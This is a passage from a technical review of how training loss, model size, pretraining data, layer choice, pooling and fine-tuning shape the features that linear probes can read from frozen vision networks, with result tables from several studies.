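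|---|---|---|
| Class labels with softmax cross-entropy | Some of the differences within a class, such as the model of a car, and properties for which an easier cue does the same job | Moderate. Controlled tests used drawn figures, and position can become easier to read instead |
| Class labels with a loss that gives high class separation | Much more of the differences within a class | Strong for categories. No direct test for pose, colour or number |
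| Agreement between altered versions | Whatever the alterations change, such as colour | Moderate. A clear theory, with mostly indirect tests |
| Rebuilding hidden parts of a picture | Little about layout, but linear probes read object categories less well | Moderate. MAE is weak on natural photographs and comparatively strong on structured tasks |
| Matching pictures with captions | Details that captions seldom mention, such as whether someone is looking up or down | Weak. CLIP and SigLIP 2 did badly on vertical gaze, but so did a supervised network |

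Comparisons between downloaded networks are often presented as tests of the training objective, even when the training data differ too. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, looked for 12 broad ImageNet categories in two vision transformers, using only the sign of each feature. They detected 11 in a supervised ViT-Base and 9 in DINOv2-Base. They state that the two networks differ only in their training objective, but DINOv2 trained on 142 million images and the supervised network on ImageNet-1k. The supervised network had also trained on the labels that make up the 12 categories, an advantage on this test. Shkolnikov's comparison of networks on hand pose has a similar problem, since the networks that did best had also trained on far more images.

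Sariyildiz and colleagues compared a supervised ResNet-50 with a DINO network trained on the same photographs, but the two training recipes altered the images differently. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found that such alterations can affect whether a network favors shape or texture more than the labels do.

The nine-loss comparison is the best controlled of these experiments, because every loss was tested with the same images, augmentations and architecture. Training lasted 146 to 196 epochs, depending on the loss, but the differences in class separation appeared early and their order changed little afterwards. Softmax cross-entropy and squared error, the two extremes in the comparison, differ by 45 points when frozen features are used to identify car models. Both losses use the same labels, so readers can infer little about a network's features from the word "supervised" unless they also know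 the loss.

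## How model size and the amount of pretraining data matter

Two networks trained with the same loss can learn different features if they differ in size or in the number of training images. Increasing either usually improves supervised features in experiments that vary them separately, and moving from ImageNet-1k to the larger ImageNet often helps more than moving to the next model size. Some properties barely change with either. For example, training on more images of the same kind does almost nothing to help a network recognise new combinations of colour and shape, but training on more varied combinations helps a great deal.

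### Why larger models are hard to compare

Larger networks usually produce longer feature vectors, such as 768 features for a ViT-B and 1,024 for a ViT-L. The extra length can raise a linear probe's score even if training added nothing, because the probe can approximate a smooth property more closely with more random features. With few labels, the extra length can also lower the score, because the probe has more weights to fit.

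Comparing each network with its own untrained copy helps to control for this, because both have the same number of features. Another option is to give all the networks outputs of the same length. In *Factors of Transferability for a Generic ConvNet Representation* (2014), Azizpour, Razavian and colleagues varied the width of their networks by changing the number of filters, but kept 4,096 units in the layer they read. They then fitted linear classifiers (support vector machines) to the frozen features.

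The number of features does not seem to have limited performance on their tasks. When they reduced the 4,096 features to the leading principal components, no task needed more than about 500, and many worked reasonably well with 5 to 50. But those tasks all involved categories, attributes or matching pictures. A detail such as the angle of a finger may depend on directions in which the features vary little, and principal component analysis discards those first.

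Larger networks have often been trained on more images too, as the best hand-pose encoders were. Even comparing models released together as a family may not isolate the effect of size. For *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained one network with 7 billion weights, then trained smaller ones to imitate it (distillation). The smaller networks may therefore have better features than they could have learned on their own.

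Training time also varies with the dataset. If every network makes the same number of passes through its pictures, ten times as many pictures means ten times as many updates to the weights. Keeping the number of updates fixed can instead put the larger dataset at a disadvantage. Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) found in *Big Transfer (BiT)* that, with the usual amount of training for ImageNet-1k, pretraining on ImageNet-21k gave lower ImageNet-1k accuracy than pretraining on ImageNet-1k itself. The larger dataset helped only when they trained for three to ten times as long.

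### Taking images and classes out of ImageNet

In 2016 many researchers credited the success of ImageNet features to the number of pictures or the number of classes. In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) trained AlexNets on versions of ImageNet-1k with fewer pictures or fewer classes and measured how much worse they did on new tasks. They fine-tuned the networks on those tasks, so most of their results are not for frozen features. The table gives mean average precision for detecting objects in PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes, and accuracy on the 397 scene types of SUN. The figures without pretraining come from other studies.

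| Pretraining | Object detection | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet-1k | 58.3 | 52.2 |
| 1,000 classes, 500 images each | 57.0 | 49.7 |
| 500 classes, 1,000 images each | 57.1 | 50.6 |
| 1,000 classes, 125 images each | 49.8 | 42.3 |
| 125 classes, 1,000 images each | 50.6 | 42.2 |
| All images, labels merged into 127 broad classes | 55.5 | 48.7 |
| None | 41.3 | 35.7 |

Halving the number of pretraining images lowered scores by 1.3 points on detection and 2.5 on scene classification, which fits Huh and colleagues' conclusion that large cuts have only a modest effect. With an eighth of the images, however, about half the benefit of pretraining disappears.

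Merging the labels kept about four fifths of the benefit. Huh and colleagues also tested these networks without fine-tuning, by finding each picture's nearest neighbours in feature space. A network trained on only the 127 broad classes was about 15% worse at recognising the original fine classes than one trained on those classes. Training on a label like "monkey" therefore left much of the difference between kinds of monkey in the features, as one would expect if training collapses classes only partly.

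Including classes from the new task in pretraining mattered surprisingly little. When researchers removed every ImageNet class that appears in PASCAL, leaving 771, the detection score fell only from 58.3 to 57.8.

For a fixed number of images, Huh and colleagues found that pretraining on fewer classes with more images each gave a very slight advantage on detection. The largest gap in their table is at 250,000 images, where the network trained on fewer classes scored 54.8 and the 1,000-class network scored 52.5. But their text gives 54.6 for what appears to be the same 1,000-class network, which would reduce the gap to 0.2.

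Azizpour and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with frozen features. They kept 10%, 20% or 50% of ImageNet-1k, either by removing whole classes or by removing images from every class. Removing classes reduced performance more at every size, however far the new task was from ImageNet. Kornblith and colleagues note the conflict without resolving it. Fine-tuning may explain it, since a network that trains further can learn distinctions that its pretraining classes did not require. Azizpour and colleagues' result is more relevant to frozen features. They also saw no sign that performance was levelling off at the full 1.3 million images.

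Adding classes can still hurt if they are unrelated to the task. Huh and colleagues split ImageNet into mostly living things and mostly inanimate objects, and trained AlexNet on one half or on both. When they retrained only the last layer of the network trained on both halves, it did worse on each half than a network trained on that half alone. When they split the classes at random, which put similar dog breeds in both halves, the extra classes helped. AlexNet is small by current standards, so a larger network might have enough capacity for both halves.

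Variety within each class seems less important, at least for fine-tuned networks. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) kept the number of images and the labels fixed while reducing the number of subclasses in each class. A threefold reduction did not affect the fine-tuned networks' robustness to images from a different source.

Self-supervised training also works nearly as well with half the data. *How Does the Spatial Distribution of Pre-training Data Affect Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2025) cites work by Cole and colleagues in which cutting the pretraining set from 1 million to 500,000 images lowered performance on new tasks by only 1% to 2%.

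### From one million pictures to 300 million

Frozen features from scene classifiers improve with more training data. Azizpour and colleagues compared a network trained on the roughly 100,000 pictures of SUN with one trained on the roughly 2.5 million scene photographs of Places. Accuracy rose from 62.6% to 69.3% on indoor scenes, from 75.9% to 82.4% on flowers and from 45.0% to 49.9% on pets. But features from ImageNet, which has about half as many pictures as Places, reached 90.5% on flowers and 78.4% on pets. For flowers and pets, training on the right classes helped more than having 25 times as many scene photographs.

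Adding Places to the ImageNet training data lowered the pets score from 78.4% to 72.4%. Training a separate network on each collection and joining their features worked better, scoring 75.6% on pets and beating the single network trained on both on nearly every task. The joined vector is twice as long, at 8,192 features, but a single network with 8,192 features trained on both collections did worse, so length does not explain the advantage.

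In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) pretrained a ResNet-101 on a much larger dataset, JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million images. An algorithm had used web data to label the images with 18,291 categories, and about 20% of the labels were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model for several tasks. Compared with ImageNet pretraining, JFT-300M pretraining raised the score from 34.3 to 36.7 for detecting objects in COCO, a set of everyday photographs, and from 62.4 to 64.8 for locating people's joints.

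They also trained on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million pictures. Detection improved roughly with the logarithm of the number of pictures, so if the trend continued, going from 100 million to a billion would add about as much as going from 10 to 100 million did. The pattern was clearest when they froze every layer before the last main stage, but fine-tuning the whole network always gave higher scores.

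This curve combines the effects of more pictures and longer training. Each network made four passes through its own subset, so the one with 30 times as many pictures also trained 30 times as long. Training time clearly mattered, since the score for the full collection rose from 35.0 after 1.3 passes to 36.8 after four. A network trained on 30 million JFT pictures scored 31.9, below the 34.5 of one trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million. The ImageNet network had made 150 passes, so it processed more pictures in total, counting repeats. ImageNet's labels were also much cleaner.

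With 30 million JFT pictures, restricting the labels to those that match ImageNet-1k classes lowered the COCO detection score only from 31.9 to 31.2. COCO may not be a demanding test of whether extra labels help, because it involves only everyday objects. The benefit of moving from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k, which adds both pictures and classes, depends heavily on the target task. Kolesnikov and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-152 with layers four times the usual width on each dataset, then fine-tuned it. Accuracy rose from 89.9% to 99.3% on flowers and from 86.2% to 92.2% on CIFAR-100, but only from 94.0% to 94.5% on pets. ImageNet-1k already covers pet breeds much better than plants. The average over the 19 VTAB tasks, which include counting and judging distance, rose by 3.8 points.

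### Larger networks trained on the same pictures

Azizpour and colleagues made networks larger in two ways. One was to widen them, from 14 million to 138 million weights. This helped most on tasks close to ImageNet, such as recognising objects, indoor scenes and pets, but it hurt results when they compared features directly to find other pictures of the same building, sculpture or object. Their widest network was OverFeat, which other researchers had designed, so it differs from the rest in more than width.

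Adding layers improved results more reliably. Going from 5 to 13 convolutional layers helped on nearly every task, although the number of weights rose only from 85 to 87 million and the feature length did not change. The exceptions were two tests of finding the same object again, such as a particular book or bottle. A network that is better at recognizing bottles as a category may be worse at distinguishing individual bottles.

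In *Could Giant Pretrained Image Models Extract Universal Representations?*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2022) provide the best comparison of the separate effects of model size and pretraining data on frozen supervised networks. They used SwinV2, a family of vision transformers that produce features at several resolutions. They froze each network and trained a large head, a separate network that takes the features as input, for each of three tasks: detecting objects in COCO, assigning one of 150 categories to every pixel (segmentation), and recognizing 400 human actions in video.

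| Frozen network | Pretraining | Detection | Segmentation | Actions in video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-T (tiny) | ImageNet-1k | 49.6 | 48.9 | 70.6 |
| SwinV2-B (base) | ImageNet-1k | 50.3 | 51.5 | 73.3 |
| SwinV2-B (base) | ImageNet-22k | 52.5 | 53.2 | 77.7 |
| SwinV2-L (large) | ImageNet-22k | 53.0 | 54.4 | 78.7 |
| SwinV2-G (giant) | 70 million pictures | 57.9 | 57.6 | 81.7 |

For the "base" model, the larger dataset added 2.2, 1.7 and 4.4 points. On ImageNet-1k, going from "tiny" to "base" added 0.7, 2.6 and 2.7 points, so size helped more than data only for segmentation. On ImageNet-22k, going from "base" to "large" added at most 1.2 points. Larger networks also have longer features, so even these small gains may not all come from better training.

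A head with many trained layers can extract information that a linear probe would miss. When Lin and colleagues tried a linear head on the video task, pretraining on ImageNet-22k instead of ImageNet-1k raised accuracy from 60.4% to 70.3%, more than twice the gain with the many-layer head. Some of what ImageNet-22k added for the linear head was therefore already in the ImageNet-1k features, but in a form that a linear classifier could not use.

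The training objective can matter more than model size or the amount of data. With the same base network, ImageNet-1k images and a linear head, a network trained to fill in masked parts of images reached 14.2% on the video task. A self-supervised network trained to compare views of an image reached 62.0%, slightly above the supervised network.

### A frozen network with three billion weights

SwinV2-G, in the last row of the table, has 3 billion weights. With those weights frozen, it scored higher on all three tasks than the fine-tuned SwinV2-L (53.0, 56.5 and 79.8). One frozen network can therefore perform well on quite different tasks if it has a large head trained for each.

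How much of its lead comes from size is unclear, because it also trained on about five times as many pictures as SwinV2-L and used a more elaborate detection head. On SwinV2-B, a better head alone raised detection from 52.5 to 53.8. Lin and colleagues had also expected larger networks to need smaller heads. On detection, SwinV2-L with ImageNet-22k scored best with a five-layer head and SwinV2-T with ImageNet-1k needed nine layers, but these networks also differ in both size and data. The researchers found no such difference on video.

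Larger self-supervised networks have since overtaken SwinV2-G, whose best scores were 60.0 on COCO detection and 57.6 on ADE20K segmentation. Siméoni and colleagues report 66.1 and 63.0 with frozen DINOv3 features.

DINOv3 reports that long training made the features of individual image patches worse in networks with more than about 300 million weights, even though these networks were meant to be better overall. DINOv3 solved this by adding a loss called Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the network. A probe that predicts depth or outlines at each point of a picture could therefore do worse on a larger model trained without this loss.

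### Small networks gain less from very large datasets

Sun and colleagues found that pretraining on JFT-300M instead of ImageNet improved COCO detection by 1.87 points for ResNet-50 and by 3 points for ResNet-152. Kolesnikov and colleagues trained five sizes of ResNet on ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-21k and JFT-300M, and found that the benefit of more data depended even more on model size. The smallest, a standard ResNet-50, sometimes did worse after training on JFT-300M than after ImageNet-21k. The larger networks did significantly better with JFT-300M than with either ImageNet dataset. Increasing model size helped much less when the networks were trained only on ImageNet-1k.

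Both studies fine-tuned the networks, so they do not directly show what a probe could recover from frozen features. Still, a reader could wrongly conclude that more data no longer helps by comparing only ResNet-50s, or that larger models no longer help by comparing only networks trained on ImageNet-1k.

Part of the problem may be that networks have to train for a long time before they benefit from a large dataset. On JFT-300M, Kolesnikov and colleagues saw almost no progress after the equivalent of eight weeks on one graphics processor, but clear progress after eight months. Small networks can also benefit through distillation. The ViT-L version of DINOv3 learned from the 7-billion-weight network and performs nearly as well on a variety of tasks.

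### More pictures or more combinations

Larger image datasets are usually also more varied. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separated amount from variety by using pictures in which two labelled properties vary, such as the shape and colour of a digit. If each property has $n$ values, there are $n^2$ combinations. The training set contains only $k$ combinations for each value, and the test uses the rest. With ten digits, ten colours and $k = 4$, a network trains on 40 of the 100 combinations. The training set might include red threes and blue fives but no blue threes.

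On coloured digits, ResNet-50s trained from scratch to name both the digit and the colour were 66.0% accurate on unseen combinations after training on 40% of the combinations, and 95.1% accurate after training on 80%. Both networks trained on 60,000 pictures, so the improvement came from the greater variety of combinations. Adding more values of each property also helped.

More pictures of the same combinations hardly helped. Uselis and colleagues gave each property three values, showed each value in only one combination, and increased the number of pictures fourfold. Accuracy on unseen combinations stayed 60% to 80% below accuracy on familiar ones. This result was almost inevitable, because if every square is red and every circle is blue, a network can name both properties from colour alone, however many pictures it trains on. But extra pictures also made no difference in a fairer version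 of the experiment, which used photographs of real objects and showed each value in two combinations.

Varied training also changed how the features represent the two properties. Uselis and colleagues call features linearly factored if the vector for a combination is the sum of one vector for each value:

$$u_{\text{red, square}} = u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{square}}$$

With this structure, the vector for a blue circle follows from three other combinations. It is the vector for a blue square, plus that for a red circle, minus that for a red square. To measure how closely a network fits this pattern, they predicted its features $f(x)$ from such sums:

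$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \lVert f(x) - u_{c_1(x)} - u_{c_2(x)} \rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert f(x) - \bar f \rVert^2}$$

Here $c_1(x)$ and $c_2(x)$ are the picture's two values, such as its colour and shape, and $\bar f$ is the average feature vector. This predicts features from properties, as the reverse score of Kutluozen and colleagues does.

They also fitted linear probes to the trained networks using pictures of every combination, including those that the networks had never seen. The results fell into three stages:

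| Combinations in training | Linear probe fitted on all combinations | Network's accuracy on unseen combinations | Structure of the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Under 80% | About chance | Properties tangled together |
| 25% to 75% | About 100% | 60% to 80% | Beginning to add up |
| Over 75% | About 100% | Over 90% on most datasets | R² above 0.8 |

In the middle stage, a probe can recover both properties perfectly even though the network's own classifier often fails on new combinations of them. A perfect probe score therefore does not mean that the features are linearly factored or that a probe fitted on a few combinations will work on others.

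Uselis and colleagues prove that if features are perfectly factored, two combinations per value are enough to train a linear classifier that recognises all the rest. Each observed combination gives one equation, in which the unknowns are the vectors for the individual values. The proof requires these vectors to span $2n - 1$ dimensions, so 60 animals and 60 backgrounds would need at least 119 features. It also assumes that the observed combinations link all the values in one chain. If red and blue occurred only on squares and circles, and green and yellow only on triangles and stars, each value would have two combinations, but they would not determine the vector for a red triangle.

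These networks learned from labels for both properties, whereas ImageNet's labels don't cover colour or position, so the three stages may not occur in ImageNet training. Uselis and colleagues also chose the version of each network that scored best on the test set, which makes the scores somewhat too high.

They then tested four pretrained networks with frozen weights. The images were drawings of abstract shapes that varied in two properties, each with 14 values. They trained probes on some combinations of the two properties and tested them on the others. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy of a linear probe, followed by that of a probe with two hidden layers.

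| Frozen network | 25% of combinations | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised, ImageNet-1k | 59 / 55 | 67 / 65 | 75 / 75 | 79 / 82 |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 60 / 67 | 71 / 80 | 76 / 88 | 80 / 92 |
| ViT-L, DINOv2 | 68 / 70 | 78 / 83 | 84 / 91 | 86 / 95 |
| ViT-L, CLIP | 61 / 64 | 70 / 74 | 75 / 79 | 76 / 84 |

Fitting the linear probe on 93% of the combinations instead of 25% added 20 points for the supervised ResNet-50. Replacing the ResNet-50 with DINOv2, a larger model trained on far more images, added only 7 to 11 points. CLIP was also trained on far more images, but with a linear probe it did no better than the two ResNets. If a probe needs to work on new combinations, the first step should therefore be to vary the combinations in its training set.

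In a stricter test, Uselis and colleagues estimated a vector for each value, using two combinations per value, and then classified new pictures with these vectors. None of the four networks classified the pictures perfectly. CLIP was best on colour and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation, and the best network for each dataset exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one property. The structure is therefore partly present in large pretrained networks. However, the four networks differ in size, data and objective, so the test cannot show which of these produced it.

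Collecting more web pictures may still leave many combinations of properties and objects missing. Uselis and colleagues counted adjective-noun pairs in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned pictures, and found that most possible pairs never occurred.

### Which properties respond to scale

Extra pretraining data helps most with categories and actions. The evidence that it helps with quantities is much weaker. Predictions of hand pose, one such quantity, improved with both a larger dataset and a larger network. But *MajorTOM:Elliot Pretrain, A Multi-Sensor, Multi-Temporal Pretraining Dataset for Earth Observation* (2026) compared pretraining on a full collection of satellite images, on a quarter of it and on only 512 image tiles. The networks predicted forest canopy height and biomass almost equally well in all three cases, and the length of training seemed to matter much more.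 Each network was pretrained only once, so small effects could have gone unnoticed.

| Target property | More pretraining data | Larger network | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object categories | Improves, especially if the new pictures cover related classes | Improves, but less with only ImageNet-1k | Azizpour and colleagues (frozen), Kolesnikov and colleagues (fine-tuned) |
| Actions in video | Improves clearly | Improves a little | Lin and colleagues (frozen) |
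| Places and outlines of objects in photographs | Improves steadily, roughly with the logarithm of the number of pictures | Improves a little, though patch features can get worse | Sun and colleagues (mostly fine-tuned), Lin and colleagues and Siméoni and colleagues (frozen) |
| Finger joints | Improves | Improves | Shkolnikov (frozen) |
| Number and depth in photographs | No change in a combined score | Not tested separately | *EgoBabyVLM* (frozen) |
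| Human similarity judgements | Levels off for networks trained on captions | No change | Muttenthaler and colleagues (frozen) |
| Identity of one particular object | Improves with more scene pictures | Often gets worse | Azizpour and colleagues (frozen) |
| Colour and shape in new combinations | No change without new combinations | Not tested separately | Uselis and colleagues (trained from scratch) |

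None of these studies fully tests how model size and pretraining data affect linear probes on supervised networks. Kolesnikov and colleagues trained networks of five sizes on each of three datasets, but fine-tuned them all. Lin and colleagues kept their networks frozen, but tested only two sizes on each ImageNet dataset and mostly used large trained heads. Fitting linear probes for pose, number and depth to a set of networks like Kolesnikov and colleagues' would show whether scale improves supervised features for these properties, as it does for categories.

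## Choosing the layer, the pooling and whether to fine-tune

Most people who need a probe can't pretrain a larger network on more pictures. They usually have a downloaded network and a probe on its penultimate layer that scores too low. They can probe another layer, combine the features from different parts of the picture differently, or fine-tune the network by continuing to train it. The first two take little compute and sometimes raise the score a great deal. Fine-tuning usually gives the highest accuracy on pictures like the training pictures, but a fine-tuned network can do worse than a frozen one on other kinds.

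### Where features stop being general

In a classic 2014 experiment, Yosinski and colleagues tested how specific a network's layers are to the classes it was trained on. They randomly divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 pictures each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. They then copied the first few layers of network A, froze them, and trained new layers on top to classify B. If accuracy fell below network B's 62.5%, the copied layers might have been too specific to A.

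A control experiment revealed a second possible cause. The researchers also copied the first layers of network B, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the same task, B. Accuracy still fell when the copied layers ended in the middle of the network, especially at layer 4 or 5. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during the original training, and the new upper layers could not relearn that fit while the lower ones stayed frozen.

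The first two layers of the network trained on A transferred to B almost perfectly. When the network was cut after layers 3 to 5, most of the drop in accuracy came from separating layers that had been trained to work together. After layers 6 and 7, most of it came from features that were too specific to A. Features transferred less well when A contained only man-made things and B only natural ones. Fine-tuning the copied layers eliminated the drop, and networks that started with layers from A averaged 1.6 points higher accuracy than networks trained only on B.

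The network is obsolete, but both problems still affect probes. If the late layers are too specific to the original classes, an earlier layer may be better. But a linear probe on an early layer replaces all the later layers with a single linear step, so a low score may only mean that the property takes more steps to compute.

### Features from every layer

In *Head2Toe*, Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues (2022) tested how much a linear probe gains from earlier layers. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k and the 19 VTAB tasks, with 1,000 labelled pictures per task.

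In their first experiment, they combined the 2,048 penultimate features with about 2,048 features from one other layer. With the best extra layer for each task, accuracy rose by 3.5% on average. The gain was larger for tasks further from ImageNet. They measured a task's closeness to ImageNet as the accuracy of a linear probe on the penultimate layer minus the accuracy of a network trained from scratch. This is 87.4 − 13.3 = 74.1 for pets and 40.4 − 87.9 = −47.5 for the location of a flat shape. Closeness and gain had a rank correlation of −0.75. Part of this correlation follows from the definition of closeness, because a low probe score makes a task count as distant and also leaves more room for improvement.

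Doubling the number of features could help by itself, so Evci and colleagues also joined the penultimate features of two ResNet-50s trained from different random weights. This control came within about 1% of the best extra layer. Even that gap overstates the layer's advantage, because the researchers picked the layer by its test score and made no such selection for the control. The first experiment is therefore weak evidence that earlier layers hold something special.

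The full method, Head2Toe, makes a stronger case. It takes features from all the layers, averages them over small regions to reduce their number, and scales each layer's features to the same overall length. That can leave more than a million features and only 1,000 labelled pictures, so the method has to discard most of them. It first trains a linear classifier with a penalty called group lasso:

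$$\lVert W\rVert_{2,1} = \sum_i s_i, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\sum_j w_{ij}^2}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of feature $i$ for class $j$, so $s_i$ measures how much the classifier uses feature $i$ over all classes. Suppose two features are identical and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on them. An L2 penalty is 1 if one feature has all the weight and 0.5 if they share it equally, so it favours spreading weight over many features. The group lasso penalty is 1 either way, so it doesn't favour spreading, and features that add little end up with a small $s_i$. Head2Toe ranks the features by $s_i$, keeps the top fraction, and trains a new linear classifier on them with no penalty. It chooses the fraction by cross-validation on the training pictures and often keeps a few thousand features.

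The table gives accuracies in per cent for the ResNet-50.

| Task | Penultimate layer | Head2Toe | Fine-tuned | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny pictures of objects (CIFAR-100) | 48.5 | 47.1 | 33.2 | 11.0 |
| Objects (Caltech-101) | 86.0 | 88.8 | 84.6 | 37.7 |
| Textures | 67.8 | 67.6 | 54.5 | 23.0 |
| Flowers | 84.8 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 40.2 |
| Pets | 87.4 | 87.6 | 79.1 | 13.3 |
| House numbers | 47.5 | 84.1 | 87.8 | 59.3 |
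| Scenes | 34.4 | 32.9 | 16.6 | 3.9 |
| Cancer in tissue samples | 83.2 | 82.1 | 82.0 | 73.5 |
| Land use from satellites | 92.4 | 94.3 | 92.5 | 84.8 |
| Aerial scenes | 73.3 | 76.0 | 73.3 | 41.6 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 73.6 | 74.1 | 73.5 | 63.1 |
| Number of objects | 39.7 | 55.3 | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Distance in generated scenes | 39.9 | 59.5 | 63.7 | 54.8 |
| Time to reach an object in a maze | 36.0 | 43.9 | 46.3 | 35.8 |
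| Distance to the nearest vehicle | 66.4 | 72.3 | 72.1 | 36.9 |
| Location of a flat shape | 40.4 | 64.9 | 94.8 | 87.9 |
| Orientation of a flat shape | 37.0 | 51.1 | 47.1 | 37.3 |
| Horizontal viewing angle | 19.6 | 39.6 | 35.0 | 20.9 |
| Elevation of the camera | 25.5 | 43.1 | 33.3 | 36.9 |
| *Average* | *57.0* | *65.8* | *63.6* | *42.1* |

Almost all of the gain comes from nine tasks, house numbers and the eight structured tasks, which gain 18 points on average. The other ten gain about half a point. Moayeri and colleagues could hardly detect written digits in most networks' final features, but the gain on house numbers shows that the earlier layers of an ImageNet network hold a good deal of information about digits that a probe on its last layer misses.

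No fixed set of layers or features would have worked for every task. Features that Head2Toe selected for one task usually did worse on another, and choosing individual features worked better than choosing whole layers.

These gains show what information the network contains, but attributing that information to ImageNet training would require running the same selection procedure on an untrained copy.

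### Whether fine-tuning only exposes existing features

Evci and colleagues have an explanation for why fine-tuning works with only 1,000 pictures. They suspect that it mostly makes existing features available to the classifier and learns few new ones. Their argument starts from the observation that fine-tuning changes the weights very little. Let $F(x)$ be the network's output for picture $x$ before fine-tuning, and $\Delta w_{ij}$ the small change in the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$. The output after fine-tuning is then approximately

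$$F_{\text{tuned}}(x) \approx F(x) + \sum_i\sum_j \Delta w_{ij}\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial w_{ij}}$$

The effect of a weight on the output is the activation $h_i$ that passes through it, multiplied by the effect of unit $j$ on the output. Collecting the terms for each activation gives

$$F_{\text{tuned}}(x) \approx F(x) + \sum_i c_i(x)\,h_i$$

This would be a linear probe on all the activations in the network if the coefficients $c_i(x)$ were the same for every picture $x$, but they vary from picture to picture. The argument therefore holds only if the weight changes are small and the coefficients are nearly constant.

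Head2Toe, a linear probe on all layers, matches fine-tuning on most of the 19 tasks, but not on locating a flat shape, where it reaches 64.9% against 94.8% for fine-tuning. A network trained from scratch on the same 1,000 pictures reaches 87.9%, so 1,000 pictures are enough to learn suitable features without pretraining. Counting with a vision transformer is another exception, with 49.3% for Head2Toe, 71.5% for fine-tuning and only 31.6% for training from scratch. Pretraining clearly helped with counting, but none of the linear probes tested recovered its full benefit.

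Neither case quite refutes the argument, because Head2Toe averages features over regions before selecting them, which may blur the location and number of small shapes. But on these two tasks, fine-tuning probably does more than expose existing features.

The average scores also make Head2Toe look better than it should, because Evci and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings for it and only four for fine-tuning. When Zhai and colleagues searched much more widely, including larger input images, their fine-tuned ResNet-50 averaged 71.2%. Head2Toe's 65.8% therefore matches fine-tuning only when the search for fine-tuning settings is limited. Its practical advantage is that it needs about 0.5% of the computation that fine-tuning does.

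### What recent networks hold at each depth

In a vision transformer, researchers can choose where within a block to read features, as well as which block to use. Each block has an attention step, which mixes information between patches, and a feedforward step, which processes each patch separately through two linear layers with a nonlinear function between them. Most people probe the output of the last block. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) probed eight points in every block of 15 networks, on 18 classification datasets.

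Reading the values just after the nonlinear function worked best in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of network and dataset. Reading them in the last block, without any search, improved on the usual choice in 63.7% of combinations. This raised average accuracy by 2.3 points, from 66.0% to 68.3%, for a supervised network with 307 million weights, but by only 0.4 points for a DINOv3 network of the same size. Using the best location for each dataset increased the gains to 4.4 and 1.7 points, though the researchers chose those locations by test accuracy. These inner layers are usually wider than the block's output, so some of the gain may come from having more features.

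Like Evci and colleagues, they found larger gains on harder tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.87. They defined difficulty as the average error of the usual probe, so this correlation also follows partly from the definition. Their comparison before and after fine-tuning is easier to interpret. On datasets very different from the pretraining images, accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer before fine-tuning but rose steadily towards the last layers afterwards.

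For a quantity such as hand pose, the choice among late layers matters less. Shkolnikov probed six 24-layer networks, none of them supervised, for the angles of finger joints. R² was between 0.11 and 0.28 at the fifth layer, peaked at the 17th or 21st, and was at most 0.025 below its peak at the last layer. Moving a few layers back is therefore unlikely to fix a poor hand-pose score from the last layer of such a network.

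Colour and texture are a better reason to use an earlier layer, especially in supervised networks. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, grouped pictures by three low-level properties (edge density, colour warmth and texture roughness) and measured what share of each picture's ten nearest neighbours in feature space came from the same group. In the early layers of all four main networks, the share was above 48%, compared with 15.2% by chance. It fell considerably in the late layers of the two supervised classifiers (a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt), but stayed high in DINOv2 and in iGPT, which was trained to predict the next pixel.

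The two supervised networks are also much smaller than the other two, so the objective may not be the only cause. As with artistic style, a probe might still recover colour from the late layers even if colour hardly affects which pictures are neighbours. If it fails on a supervised network, an early layer is the obvious one to try next. In iGPT, the last layers are instead a risky choice for object categories, because they no longer group pictures by meaning as the middle layers do.

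### What averaging over the picture removes

Before fitting a probe, most people average the features over all the places in the picture. This can drown out information about a small object. Suppose that a picture has $N$ patches and that changing the object affects $M$ of them, by $\Delta\bar{x}$ on average. The averaged features then change by about

$$\Delta z \approx \frac{M}{N}\,\Delta\bar{x}$$

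If the object covers 2 of 200 patches, only 1% of the change remains. A linear probe could multiply the features by 100 to compensate, but that would also multiply the variation from the rest of the picture.

*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) tested this with a frozen SigLIP network. Each picture showed one small target among 10 to 50 other shapes, and the probe had to predict the target's colour and shape. An answer counted as correct only if the probe was also right on a copy of the picture with a different target. With features averaged over the whole picture, or with the network's own summary vector, accuracy was at most 3.5%, hardly better than chance (2.8%). Averaging only the patches that covered the target raised it to 99.3%, which shows that the frozen features contained the target's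 colour and shape.

The remedy that people can use without knowing the target's location is attention pooling. It learns one vector $q$ and uses it to give each patch a weight:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot \tilde{x}_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot \tilde{x}_j/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad z = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ holds the $d$ features of patch $i$, and $\tilde{x}_i$ is the same vector after normalisation. Patches that match $q$ get large weights, and the rest get weights close to zero. This weighting raised accuracy to 93.5% without labels for the target's location.

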